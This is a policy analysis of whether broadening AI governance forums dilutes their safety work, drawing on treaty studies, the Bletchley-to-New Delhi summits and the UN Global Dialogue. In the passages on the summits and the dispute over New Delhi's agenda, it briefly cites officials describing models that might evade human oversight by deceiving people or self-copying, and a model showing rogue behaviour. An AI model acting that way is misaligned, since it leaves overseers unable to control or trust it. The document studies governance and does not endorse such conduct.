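This is a good argument for technical work in an AI forum of any size. If governments could agree that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a specified attack without human help, each would know better what its own restraint achieves. But negotiators can choose a threshold without knowing where the danger begins. No player could dispute that 150 chips would prevent the loss, but a government may suspect that a rival proposed an AI threshold for commercial reasons. In that case, agreeing on a number would not remove the uncertainty that undermined cooperation in the Magdeburg groups.

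The analogy is also weak because extra chips from one player in the game can make up for another's shortfall, but nothing similar is possible in the case Adan warns about, where one country's lapse endangers all the others.

Barrett and Dannenberg used only groups of ten, so they could not show how group size affects the results. Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one player bought far fewer chips than promised. A larger group is more likely to include such a player, but each player's share of the total is smaller, so the others could make up the shortfall more easily.

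### Civil society and public support

A forum may also need public support, particularly if its decisions are costly. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three survey experiments on how the presence of civil society groups affects people's view of climate negotiations. The experiments were run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

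Gampfer describes an experiment in which participants filled five places in their country's delegation to a climate conference. Most chose two or three people from government and the rest from civil society. Telling some of them beforehand that talks should be transparent and representative, and others that talks should be effective, made no difference to their choices.

In another experiment, some participants saw a delegation of government officials only, while others saw the same delegation with an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association added. The two sets of participants gave very similar ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness, though respondents somewhat distrusted the business representatives.

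In a third experiment, participants rated a delegation and then learned that its membership would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply when civil society was about to lose its places and rose substantially when it was about to gain some.

Gampfer concludes that excluding civil society to simplify bargaining would clearly do harm, at least in democracies. The third experiment supports this for a forum that already admits such groups. For a new forum, the evidence suggests otherwise, since people who had never seen a mixed delegation rated an all-government one about as highly. It may be easier to start with a narrow range of participants than to narrow it later. The third experiment probably also exaggerates the effect, because asking people for a new rating right after announcing a change encourages them to react to it.

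Governments seem to consider public opinion when they include civil society groups. Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer (2014), in *Civil society participation in global governance*, studied which countries included such groups in their official delegations to UN climate conferences between 1995 and 2005. They paired each country with every other and used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether one country's choice affected the other's. A country with many ties to others through international organisations was about 5 to 7% more likely to include civil society if its counterpart had done so the year before. For countries with few such ties, the counterpart's choice had no detectable effect.

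Böhmelt and colleagues also surveyed 50 government delegates at the 2011 conference in Durban. Among those whose delegations included civil society groups, 88% thought it important for the groups to observe the talks and report to the public at home, and 79% agreed that including them made it easier to win citizens' support. Only 19% thought it important for the groups to give press interviews on the government's behalf.

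A need for expertise does not seem to explain the practice, because countries with weaker civil services did not rely on outside groups significantly more. Governments that invite outsiders to an AI forum for the same reasons might choose groups that are well known at home over groups that can test models. Böhmelt and colleagues did not examine whether the groups changed what the conferences agreed. They cite a review by Bernauer and Betzold, which found only episodic evidence that civil society participation makes environmental agreements more effective.

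### What negotiators think of smaller forums

People who attend large conferences know the faults of these meetings well, and some would like more done elsewhere. Mattias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi of Linköping University asked participants at the 2013 and 2014 UN climate conferences which other forums were important for tackling climate change. They received 922 responses, according to ScienceNordic's *Is the UN too slow to tackle climate change?* (2015). Respondents could name any forum, and the researchers sorted the answers by type.

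Large UN-led forums had the most support, from 43% of government representatives and 32% of those from non-governmental organisations. Minilateral groups such as the G7 and G20 were more popular with North American and European officials than with others, but the Europeans preferred that small groups focus on the economy, while the North Americans preferred a focus on climate. Falkner (2015) commented in *Towards minilateralism* that participants no longer saw the UN process as the only one that mattered but agreed on little that could replace it.

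ScienceNordic reports growing support for smaller forums, but its figures are for local and national ones. Between the two conferences, support rose from 1% to 10% for local forums and from 5% to 13% for national forums. Neither type is a small group of states, so the figures are weak evidence on whether a few major powers should negotiate separately. Two conferences are also too few to establish a trend. Harriet Bulkeley, a geographer at Durham University, pointed out that people who attend UN meetings could be expected to favour them, and wanted the same question put to people elsewhere.

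Small size has not been enough to make climate forums effective. *Exclusive approaches to climate governance* (2014) examined some of the most important alternatives to the UN process and found no panacea among them. It argues that clever design cannot remove the underlying difficulty of the problem, though smaller forums may help countries learn from one another.

A more recent survey suggests that many participants would rather change a large forum's rules. Linköping University (2026) describes a survey experiment in which government delegates and observers from the 2024 climate conference in Baku wanted less attention to new agreements and more to carrying out existing ones, with better monitoring of countries' commitments. They also supported requiring consensus only for the most important matters and deciding the rest by majority vote. Delegates and observers differed on which groups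 should be represented and how much influence each should have. Members of an AI forum might therefore agree more easily on a different voting rule for technical work than on whom to leave out.

### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Unlike opinion surveys, treaty records show what governments did. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues used them to test the supposed trade-off between breadth and depth. They counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. All the agreements were open to every country, and the number of ratifications ranged from 1 to 180.

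The researchers measured depth by several features of a treaty instead of on a single scale. They read each treaty and recorded whether it contained numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, a dispute settlement procedure, financial or technical assistance, and a secretariat. They expected the first three to discourage countries from joining and the others to attract them.

They analysed the counts with negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more widely than a simpler random process would produce. The model also allows for how long each treaty has been open:

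expected ratifications = years open × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is 1 if a treaty has a given feature and 0 if not, so having the feature multiplies the expected number of ratifications by exp(*b*). For numerical targets, *b* is −0.356 and exp(*b*) is 0.70, which means 30% fewer ratifications. The model also controls for the treaty's subject and whether it deals with a global public good. The ranges in this table follow from the published standard errors.

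| Treaty feature | Change in expected ratifications | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

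Numerical targets made countries less likely to ratify, but monitoring and enforcement had no detectable effect. Assistance more than offset the effect of targets. By these estimates, a treaty with both targets and assistance for all members would have about 26% more ratifications than one with neither. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers do not necessarily need to water down global treaties to get more countries to join.

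The result for monitoring and enforcement is weaker than it looks. The ranges are wide enough to include a fall of about a fifth. Bernauer and colleagues also recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, not how strong they were. They accept that many may be little more than nominal, in which case countries would have had no reason to avoid them.

The huge figure for assistance to developing countries probably doesn't measure the effect of assistance alone. Negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when they need both rich and poor countries to join, so the aim of wide participation may explain both the assistance and the membership.

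Ratification can also commit members to different things. The model predicted that 64 countries would have ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but 109 had. Bernauer and colleagues classed it as a treaty with numerical targets, but only a listed group of countries had targets, and others could join without them. This fits Gilligan's argument that a broad agreement can still require a lot of some members, and it may be one reason the model's prediction was so low.

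Spilker and Koubi, who also worked on the 211-treaty study, reached a less hopeful result with different data. They followed 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. Countries were also less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority. Combining treaty features into a single concept of hardness can hide the differences that Bernauer and colleagues found, but tracking each country's decisions can reveal obstacles that a total count misses. Because such similar samples gave different answers, it would be unwise to tell an AI forum that strict rules will not deter members.

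### Treaties that never formed

A sample of treaties leaves out negotiations that failed, and this selection bias could be badly misleading. In an invented example, governments start 100 negotiations on strict treaties and 100 on loose ones. Twenty of the strict negotiations produce a treaty, with an average of 100 ratifications each, while 80 of the loose ones do, with an average of 110. A researcher who studied only the 100 finished treaties would find that strictness reduces ratifications by only 9%, and would miss that four out of five attempts at a strict treaty had failed.

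Bernauer and colleagues accept that the trade-off may exist while governments are setting the agenda and bargaining. They think they have probably underestimated how much targets deter countries from joining, because negotiators may already have weakened the text to attract members. But they argue that bargaining can't have removed everything countries disliked, because the resulting treaties would then have similar numbers of members, and the numbers vary enormously. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis for countries grouped by population, income and type of government.

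These checks make it less likely that powerful countries' preferences explain the results. They cannot supply the missing data on failed negotiations, and many strict treaties may have failed even though the surviving ones vary widely.

Bernauer and colleagues also studied the reverse of the effect that critics of broad AI forums fear. They asked whether a demanding text reduces the number of countries that join, not whether having many countries at the table makes the text less demanding. They recognised that the number of negotiators could affect a treaty's design, but accounting for this would have required a separate outside influence on each of eight design features, which they considered impossible to find.

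The measure of depth is also legal. A declaration that set out exactly how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge would count as having no specific obligation if it contained no numerical goal, while a treaty with a numerical target and an enforcement body would count as deep even if its target had little to do with the worst hazard. Legal depth is therefore a poor guide to how much technical work a forum does, especially since most AI summit texts are voluntary and need no ratification.

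### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

Both the experiments and the treaty data suggest that members' own benefits matter a great deal. In groups of 4 and 10, players gave more when each token returned more to them, and treaties that offered assistance had more members. This gives some support to offering access to computing power in return for safety promises. But a country can join a treaty without contributing to its purpose, and neither study measured whether assistance took time away from technical subjects.

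Precision had apparently conflicting effects in the Magdeburg experiment and the treaty data, but it applied to different things. Knowing the exact threshold for danger made cooperation among the students almost certain, while setting numerical targets for governments' duties reduced treaty membership by about 30%. The students also couldn't avoid the loss by leaving the game, whereas a government can decline to ratify a treaty and still benefit if others keep to it.

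An AI forum could therefore lose members by setting exact obligations, but establishing exactly what makes a model dangerous could increase cooperation. Scientists and test laboratories can do much of this technical work before any government has to accept an obligation.

Counting ratifications also leaves out what happened afterwards. The Magdeburg groups that did not know the threshold pledged more than 150 chips on average but bought fewer than 80. A researcher who had recorded only the pledges would have judged these groups the most cooperative.

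## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI safety. By 2026, 90 countries backed a summit declaration, and the word "safety" was gone. Critics of broadening would expect this pattern, but much else changed over the same period. The most useful evidence therefore comes from moments when either the wording or the membership changed without the other.

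| Summit | Who came | Who signed | Notable non-signatories | Main themes | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | The same 28 and the EU, then New Zealand in 2024 | None of those present | Safety of frontier AI | Government testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | About 30 governments | Leaders' declaration: 10 states and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 states and the EU | China | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Safety frameworks, from 16 companies |
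| Paris, February 2025 | Over 100 countries | 57 states, plus organisations | United States, United Kingdom | Access, work, energy, trust | Seoul frameworks fell due |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Over 100 countries | 90 states, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa | Access, growth, skills, trusted AI | Usage data and multilingual testing, from 13 companies |

Published counts of the signatories differ, mostly because they mix states with organisations. The French presidency's list of signatories to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries. Excluding a duplicate entry for Estonia, it contains 57 states and 15 organisations, including UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. Business Standard (2025) gives 58 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government,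 business and international organisations* gives 61.

The Indian government first announced 88 endorsers in New Delhi, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, the figure in the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

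Attendance grew far more than the list of signatories. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports about 600,000 attendees in New Delhi and more than 300 exhibitors in ten pavilions. Most of those visitors must have come for a trade fair, and they had no chance to affect the declaration. A Council of the EU paper dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened, contains a revised draft that matches the final text almost word for word (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

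### Hazards, severe risks and promises in the texts

Three of the earlier measures suit all the summit texts: hazards named, specific commitments, and share of the agenda, measured here as the share of each text's words that deal with severe risks. A word counts if its sentence mentions frontier or advanced AI or a severe harm, or continues a point about either. The count excludes titles, footnotes and closing lists of signatories, and the shares are approximate because some sentences are hard to classify.

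| Text | States | Hazards named | Share on severe risks | Specific commitments on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation | About 50% | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 10 | None | Under 10% | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | About 40% | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
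| Paris statement | 57 | Threats to the integrity of information | 0% | None |
| New Delhi declaration | 90 | None | 0% | None |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Six months later, ministers in Seoul described models that might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. In Paris, the only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". In New Delhi, the signatories noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" was still important, but their statement does not contain the words "risk" or "harm".

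Singh and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of references to AI safety. They found 15 in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The steady fall is suggestive, but counting words can make a text look more technical than it is. The Seoul declaration has nearly as many references as the Bletchley text but names no hazards. Most of its uses of "safety" are in names, such as the AI Safety Summit and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or in the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity".

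Besides safety, the New Delhi declaration drops the commitment to human rights that all of the earlier texts contain. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, usually describing a charter, platform or set of principles that the signatories "take note of" or "recognize". If developing countries' priorities had simply crowded out safety, the text ought to contain firmer promises on access to computing power or on training, but it does not.

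### Seoul added subjects before the summits added states

The summits' scope first widened in Seoul, although membership did not grow. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024) contains all three Seoul texts. Its ministerial statement lists 27 countries, 25 of which had been at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland were no longer on the list, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

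This almost unchanged group put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. The ministers' sections on those two subjects cover government services, copyright, low-power chips, retraining and digital literacy. New members cannot explain this wider agenda, because there were hardly any. The Bletchley countries had also already promised in their declaration to help developing countries build AI capacity and to "broaden" cooperation on frontier risks to more countries.

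By the definitions used here, Seoul both diluted and strengthened the agenda. The widening reduced the share of the text on severe risks from about half to about two fifths, but ministers described those risks more precisely. At Bletchley governments had expressed concern about "biotechnology". In Seoul ministers described a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, which is close to something a laboratory can test. They also listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's safeguards, its resistance to attack and the wider system someone might build it into.

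The Seoul texts also allow a comparison between a smaller and a larger group, with the same hosts and technology. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met on 21 May, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU met on 22 May. The ministers' text was much sharper on hazards, whereas theories that favour small groups predict a sharper text from the leaders, who were all American allies or close partners.

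The comparison is weaker evidence against those theories than it first appears, because leaders usually leave detail to ministers, and officials probably planned the two texts together. The leaders also attached a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which described possible steps such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and building tests jointly. Much of this requires governments to trust one another with sensitive material, and the smaller group went further in this area. The ministers planned to share good practice and test datasets, but their statement doesn't mention sharing information about particular models.

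China's absence from the ministerial statement complicates both sides of the argument. Ministers may have found it easier to agree on precise language without China, or the precise language may have put China off. Either way, one of the two countries that matter most to frontier AI did not sign the most specific text of the series, though both had signed the more general one at Bletchley.

The ministers' most technical promise was to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, with "the ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. The students in Magdeburg needed a shared threshold before they could cooperate. The Paris statement contains no threshold and no reference to the plan.

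### What companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

Companies kept more of their commitments. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies agreed in Seoul that each would set out the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, how it would test whether a model was nearing that level, and which safeguards it would apply. If the safeguards could not keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each promised to publish a framework covering these points by the Paris summit.

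Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind before the Seoul summit opened, but the commitments seem to have spread the practice. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and xAI released a draft. Companies acting only for their own reasons would probably not have published so close together.

Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had published no framework when the Paris summit closed. Zhipu's case matters for broadening because its signature had brought a Chinese developer into a mainly Western group but had not led to a framework by the deadline. The frameworks that other companies published differed in strictness because each company decided what level of risk it considered intolerable.

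In New Delhi, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, which officials could use to study effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to help develop tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that organisations keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods, and gives no deadline for either promise.

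| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 13 |
| Main task | Publish a framework for severe risks | Publish usage findings and support multilingual tests |
| Could it stop a release? | Yes, if safeguards fall short | No |
| Main beneficiaries | Anyone exposed to a dangerous model | Officials planning for jobs and skills, and speakers of neglected languages |

Under the promise on usage data, companies would provide information but would not have to change their products. Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme and helped to organise the summit, had wanted firms to make such data available to governments, much as Anthropic already published its own. He told a reporter in the week before the summit that getting them to agree was a "work in progress".

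The promise on evaluation is more relevant to technical risk than it looks, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in Gujarati, and testers who work only in English would miss this. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment clear but nonbinding and credit years of research and advocacy for it. But its stated purpose is to make AI work better for more people, and a company could keep the promise by testing translation without testing for danger. Ministers in Seoul had already called for test methods that take account of linguistic diversity, so the idea did not depend on the participation of 90 countries.

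The number of endorsing states more than tripled between the two summits, while the number of companies hardly changed. Company promises still became weaker, which probably had more to do with what the hosts asked of the companies than with how many companies took part.

### Paris and its hosts' priorities

At the Paris summit, the number of states signing roughly doubled, and the statement no longer mentioned frontier AI. France, with India as co-chair, had also chosen a different subject. The statement's six priorities include access to AI, the future of work, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. Participants discussed AI's energy use "at a Summit for the first time". The signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety but only "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there.

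Preparations for the summit suggest that the hosts influenced the breadth of the agenda more than the size of the group did. A working group on AI governance met for seven months beforehand, co-chaired by Abhishek Singh and the French diplomat Henri Verdier. It had 29 states, about as many as Bletchley, along with six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group adopted "a broad lens" that ran from technical standards to public policy. The variety of participants may also have broadened its agenda.

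Despite its size, the Paris summit produced some specific commitments, on subjects the hosts cared about. Nine countries founded a platform for public-interest AI, and Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, announced that the agency would open an observatory on AI and energy on 10 April.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. According to Singh and colleagues, Britain objected that it lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. The United States set out its position in a speech by the vice president, who complained of excessive European regulation and wanted to talk about opportunities. No single change of wording was likely to satisfy both governments. Because signing was optional, France and India kept their text without the signature of the United States, the country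 with most of the world's AI computing power.

### More signatures and a vaguer text in New Delhi

A year later both governments signed. The American delegation said as it did so that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally, which suggests that it saw no such mechanism in the New Delhi declaration. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. The New Delhi text contains no reference to the UN and adds a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty".

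Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain from its stated objections, because the New Delhi text has nothing on national security and less on global governance than the declaration Britain had declined to sign. Britain may have judged that staying outside a second time would be worse than signing something harmless. China, the other G7 members and Russia, which had not been at Bletchley, also signed.

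This is the best evidence from the summits that seeking signatures weakens a text. It fits Barrett's expectation that an agreement joined by nearly every country will require little of them. But the signatures that most plausibly depended on vague wording were those of the United States and perhaps Britain, both founding members. Forty of the New Delhi signatories had not signed in Paris, and there is no sign that Bhutan, Fiji or Paraguay, which were among them, objected to a paragraph on biological weapons.

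Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophe at Bletchley in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". They may have been outnumbered, or they may have cared less by then. Two of them had already dropped "safety" from the names of their national institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

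Safety also had a larger place in the organisation of the New Delhi summit than it had in Paris. One of the summit's seven working groups, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, was called Safe and Trusted AI. The group proposed a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice for testing AI, which countries in the Global South could adapt to their own needs. The declaration's signatories "recognize the development" of this library, called the Trusted AI Commons.

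Membership alone does not explain the agenda, because the larger summit brought back the safety working group, although its declaration was weaker. A working group can produce something useful without every government's approval, while a declaration has to be acceptable to whoever the host most wants to sign it. However, using the library and contributing to it are voluntary, and safety had only one of seven working groups after once being the subject of an entire summit.

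Twenty-five countries and international organisations also went further than the joint text by endorsing a separate charter on spreading access to AI. This is a version of Gilligan's solution, in which willing members commit to more and the others still take part. The same approach would have allowed a separate text on severe risks, but the summit produced none.

### The dispute over New Delhi's agenda

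People involved in AI governance were arguing about dilution before the summit opened. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried "that this broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". His complaint was about scope, and he said a good consultant would tell a host with seven themes to push one or two.

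Velasco objected to the breadth of the membership, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. She thought it would make no sense to tell every government about the latest capabilities of a model that had shown signs of rogue behaviour inside a facility. She would move such matters to a smaller forum and keep a larger one for the public uses of AI.

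This argument is persuasive about secrets. A government that has found a dangerous flaw will not describe it to 90 others, some of them hostile, before it has a remedy. The argument is less persuasive about declarations and published commitments, which contain no secrets. Bletchley was also broader than the small circle of AI powers proposed in this argument. *Transformer* counts only the United States and China as able to develop frontier models, so 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley were outsiders by that standard. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended, and they did not stop the others from naming severe risks.

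Abhishek Singh denied that the summit lacked focus and called its agenda "wide and comprehensive". He said the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "the worst has not come true". That is a weak reason to spend less time on a severe risk, since many precautions are worth taking against things that have not happened in two years. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged, in the week before its article, that their newest models might pose serious dangers.

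Supporters of broader membership had a better argument about who was missing. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a research organisation, said that the field of AI safety had not done a good job of bringing the Global South into the conversation. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said mainstream discussions had left out the region's expertise and realities. If Adams is right, a forum without these experts will overlook hazards that they would recognise, whether or not every country deserves a seat.

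The New Delhi declaration gives that argument little support because it lists fewer specific hazards than the Bletchley text. The summit's gains came from experts and developers, not from the declaration. Adams and partners in India, Brazil and other places planned to use the summit to launch a Global South research network on AI safety, and companies made their promise on multilingual testing. A forum might get much of the same benefit by admitting researchers from more countries, without making its declaration harder to agree on.

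One governance expert, whom *Transformer* does not name, valued the summit mainly for keeping the series going, so that governments would already have a meeting scheduled if something went badly wrong in 2029. A standing forum would be useful in an emergency, and more so if the countries involved had all attended before. But governments that had only discussed AI's dangers in general terms would have to start the technical work during the crisis.

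### Plans for Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape its themes and recruit senior participants. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups will take part in the summit and can join preparatory events called Road to Geneva. International organisations will also take part in the summit. The Swiss Federal Council expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or the political results.

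The Swiss government wants broad participation in the Geneva summit. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said in July that participation by everyone, including developing countries, was one of the questions Switzerland wanted to stress. He also wanted closer links between rule-making, science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In a speech that Digital Watch published as *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on all four earlier summits and help less well-resourced communities find their way among the many existing forums.

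Swiss politicians have pressed for a return to severe risks. Members of parliament from every parliamentary group want global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, described their joint motion in a column on 25 November, *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026). He asks for an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, comparable to those for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. He also asks for standards and independent testing, since developers now largely check their own models, and proposes that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute do for AI what the Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. The government hesitated at first, he writes, but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

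As of December 2026, the official priorities are still prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" has returned, but without a list of hazards or a promise of testing. If a summit as open as New Delhi's later names severe dangers and sets dates for dealing with them, the number of countries will be a poor explanation for why these were missing in 2026. The evidence will be stronger if the United States and China both sign.

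## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN held an even broader forum, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the venue for the 2027 summit. All 193 UN member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If adding states dilutes technical work, the effect should be easiest to see here. But the Dialogue also admitted companies, academics and civil society groups, whose priorities differed from those of governments, so the effect of adding states is hard to isolate.

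In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments promised to create the Dialogue. The General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, as a place to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The United States did not block the resolution, presumably because the Dialogue could only hold discussions. A month later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

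The resolution names seven subjects. According to the United Nations website, the organisers grouped them into four clusters, each with its own plenary session.

| Cluster | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
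| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatibility of governance approaches |
| Human rights | Protection of human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The Dialogue put safety in the same cluster as the question of how different countries' rules fit together. Because the whole Assembly adopted the list of subjects, the wide membership may have broadened the scope before the Dialogue met. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also object to the order of the clusters, arguing that putting opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights reflects a belief that more AI is always desirable. The order is weak evidence of such a belief, since every cluster had a plenary.

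Attendance counts vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence" of the United States, but Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke for it. She was a working-level official at a meeting attended by dozens of ministers.

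### Priorities in the consultation

From January 2026 the organisers held thematic and regional consultations and invited written submissions from anyone interested. They received more than 1,500 submissions, according to IT-Online. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of participant.

The submission from CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, reproduces the form. The form listed the resolution's seven subjects and asked respondents to choose up to four that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Transparency and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social and economic implications.

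This suggests that adding states and adding other kinds of participants may push a forum's agenda in opposite directions. If so, critics who blame "inclusion" for diluting the safety agenda are conflating two different changes.

But a ranking does not show how far apart the groups were. Respondents could choose four subjects, so many may have chosen both safety and capacity-building, as CCG Delhi did. The invented figures below give two cases that would produce the same first places, each with 100 governments and 100 other participants.

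| | Governments choosing capacity-building | Governments choosing safety | Others choosing capacity-building | Others choosing safety | Overall support for safety | After adding 100 governments | After adding 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups nearly agree | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Groups disagree | 90% | 40% | 30% | 85% | 62.5% | 55% | 70% |

In the first case, adding governments does not reduce support for safety. In the second, adding governments noticeably lowers that support, while adding other participants raises it. The ranking is equally consistent with both cases.

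The inference also depends on which governments join. The ranking covers all governments that responded, including any that had been at Bletchley, so it would predict the effect of expansion only if the newcomers had similar priorities. They probably do lean towards capacity-building. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, includes most of the states that were absent from Bletchley. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Iraq spoke for the group and for China, and asked for meaningful steps to address gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills, according to CSIS.

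New participants differ in influence because governments can object to a UN text, while civil society groups cannot. Adding a hundred such groups might therefore change what people discuss over the two days without changing what the forum agrees on.

### What respondents meant by safety

The respondents selected themselves, so their answers can't be generalised to governments or civil society as a whole. The wording probably also affected the result, because the question was about each organisation's own engagement. A laboratory that tests AI models would naturally choose safety, and a ministry that runs training schemes has reason to choose capacity-building.

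A more serious difficulty is that "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers far more than the dangers of frontier models. CCG Delhi chose it but, in explaining its choice, asked the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity". It wanted the UN to give priority to risks to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, and more attention to vulnerable people, including the workers who label data for AI companies. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" and instead stressed human control of AI and legal liability for the companies that make it.

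Voting for safety could therefore mean opposing more time on the hazards that ministers had described in Seoul. Adding civil society groups might increase a forum's attention to safety in this broad sense while reducing the share that goes to biological weapons or loss of control. It would also bring in hazards that governments had neglected, which strengthens the agenda if strength is measured by the range of hazards covered.

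"Capacity-building" is an equally broad term. It can mean cheap computing power for start-ups or training for officials to test the AI systems their hospitals buy. At the Dialogue, Urvashi Aneja called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to eTrade for all. A government that put capacity-building first may have wanted the means to do safety work itself.

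Some civil society groups also asked for capacity-building. The Global South Alliance called for a roadmap for national capacity-building and a way to track the money spent on it (GSA, 2026). Governments and everyone else differed less sharply in what they wrote than in their rankings.

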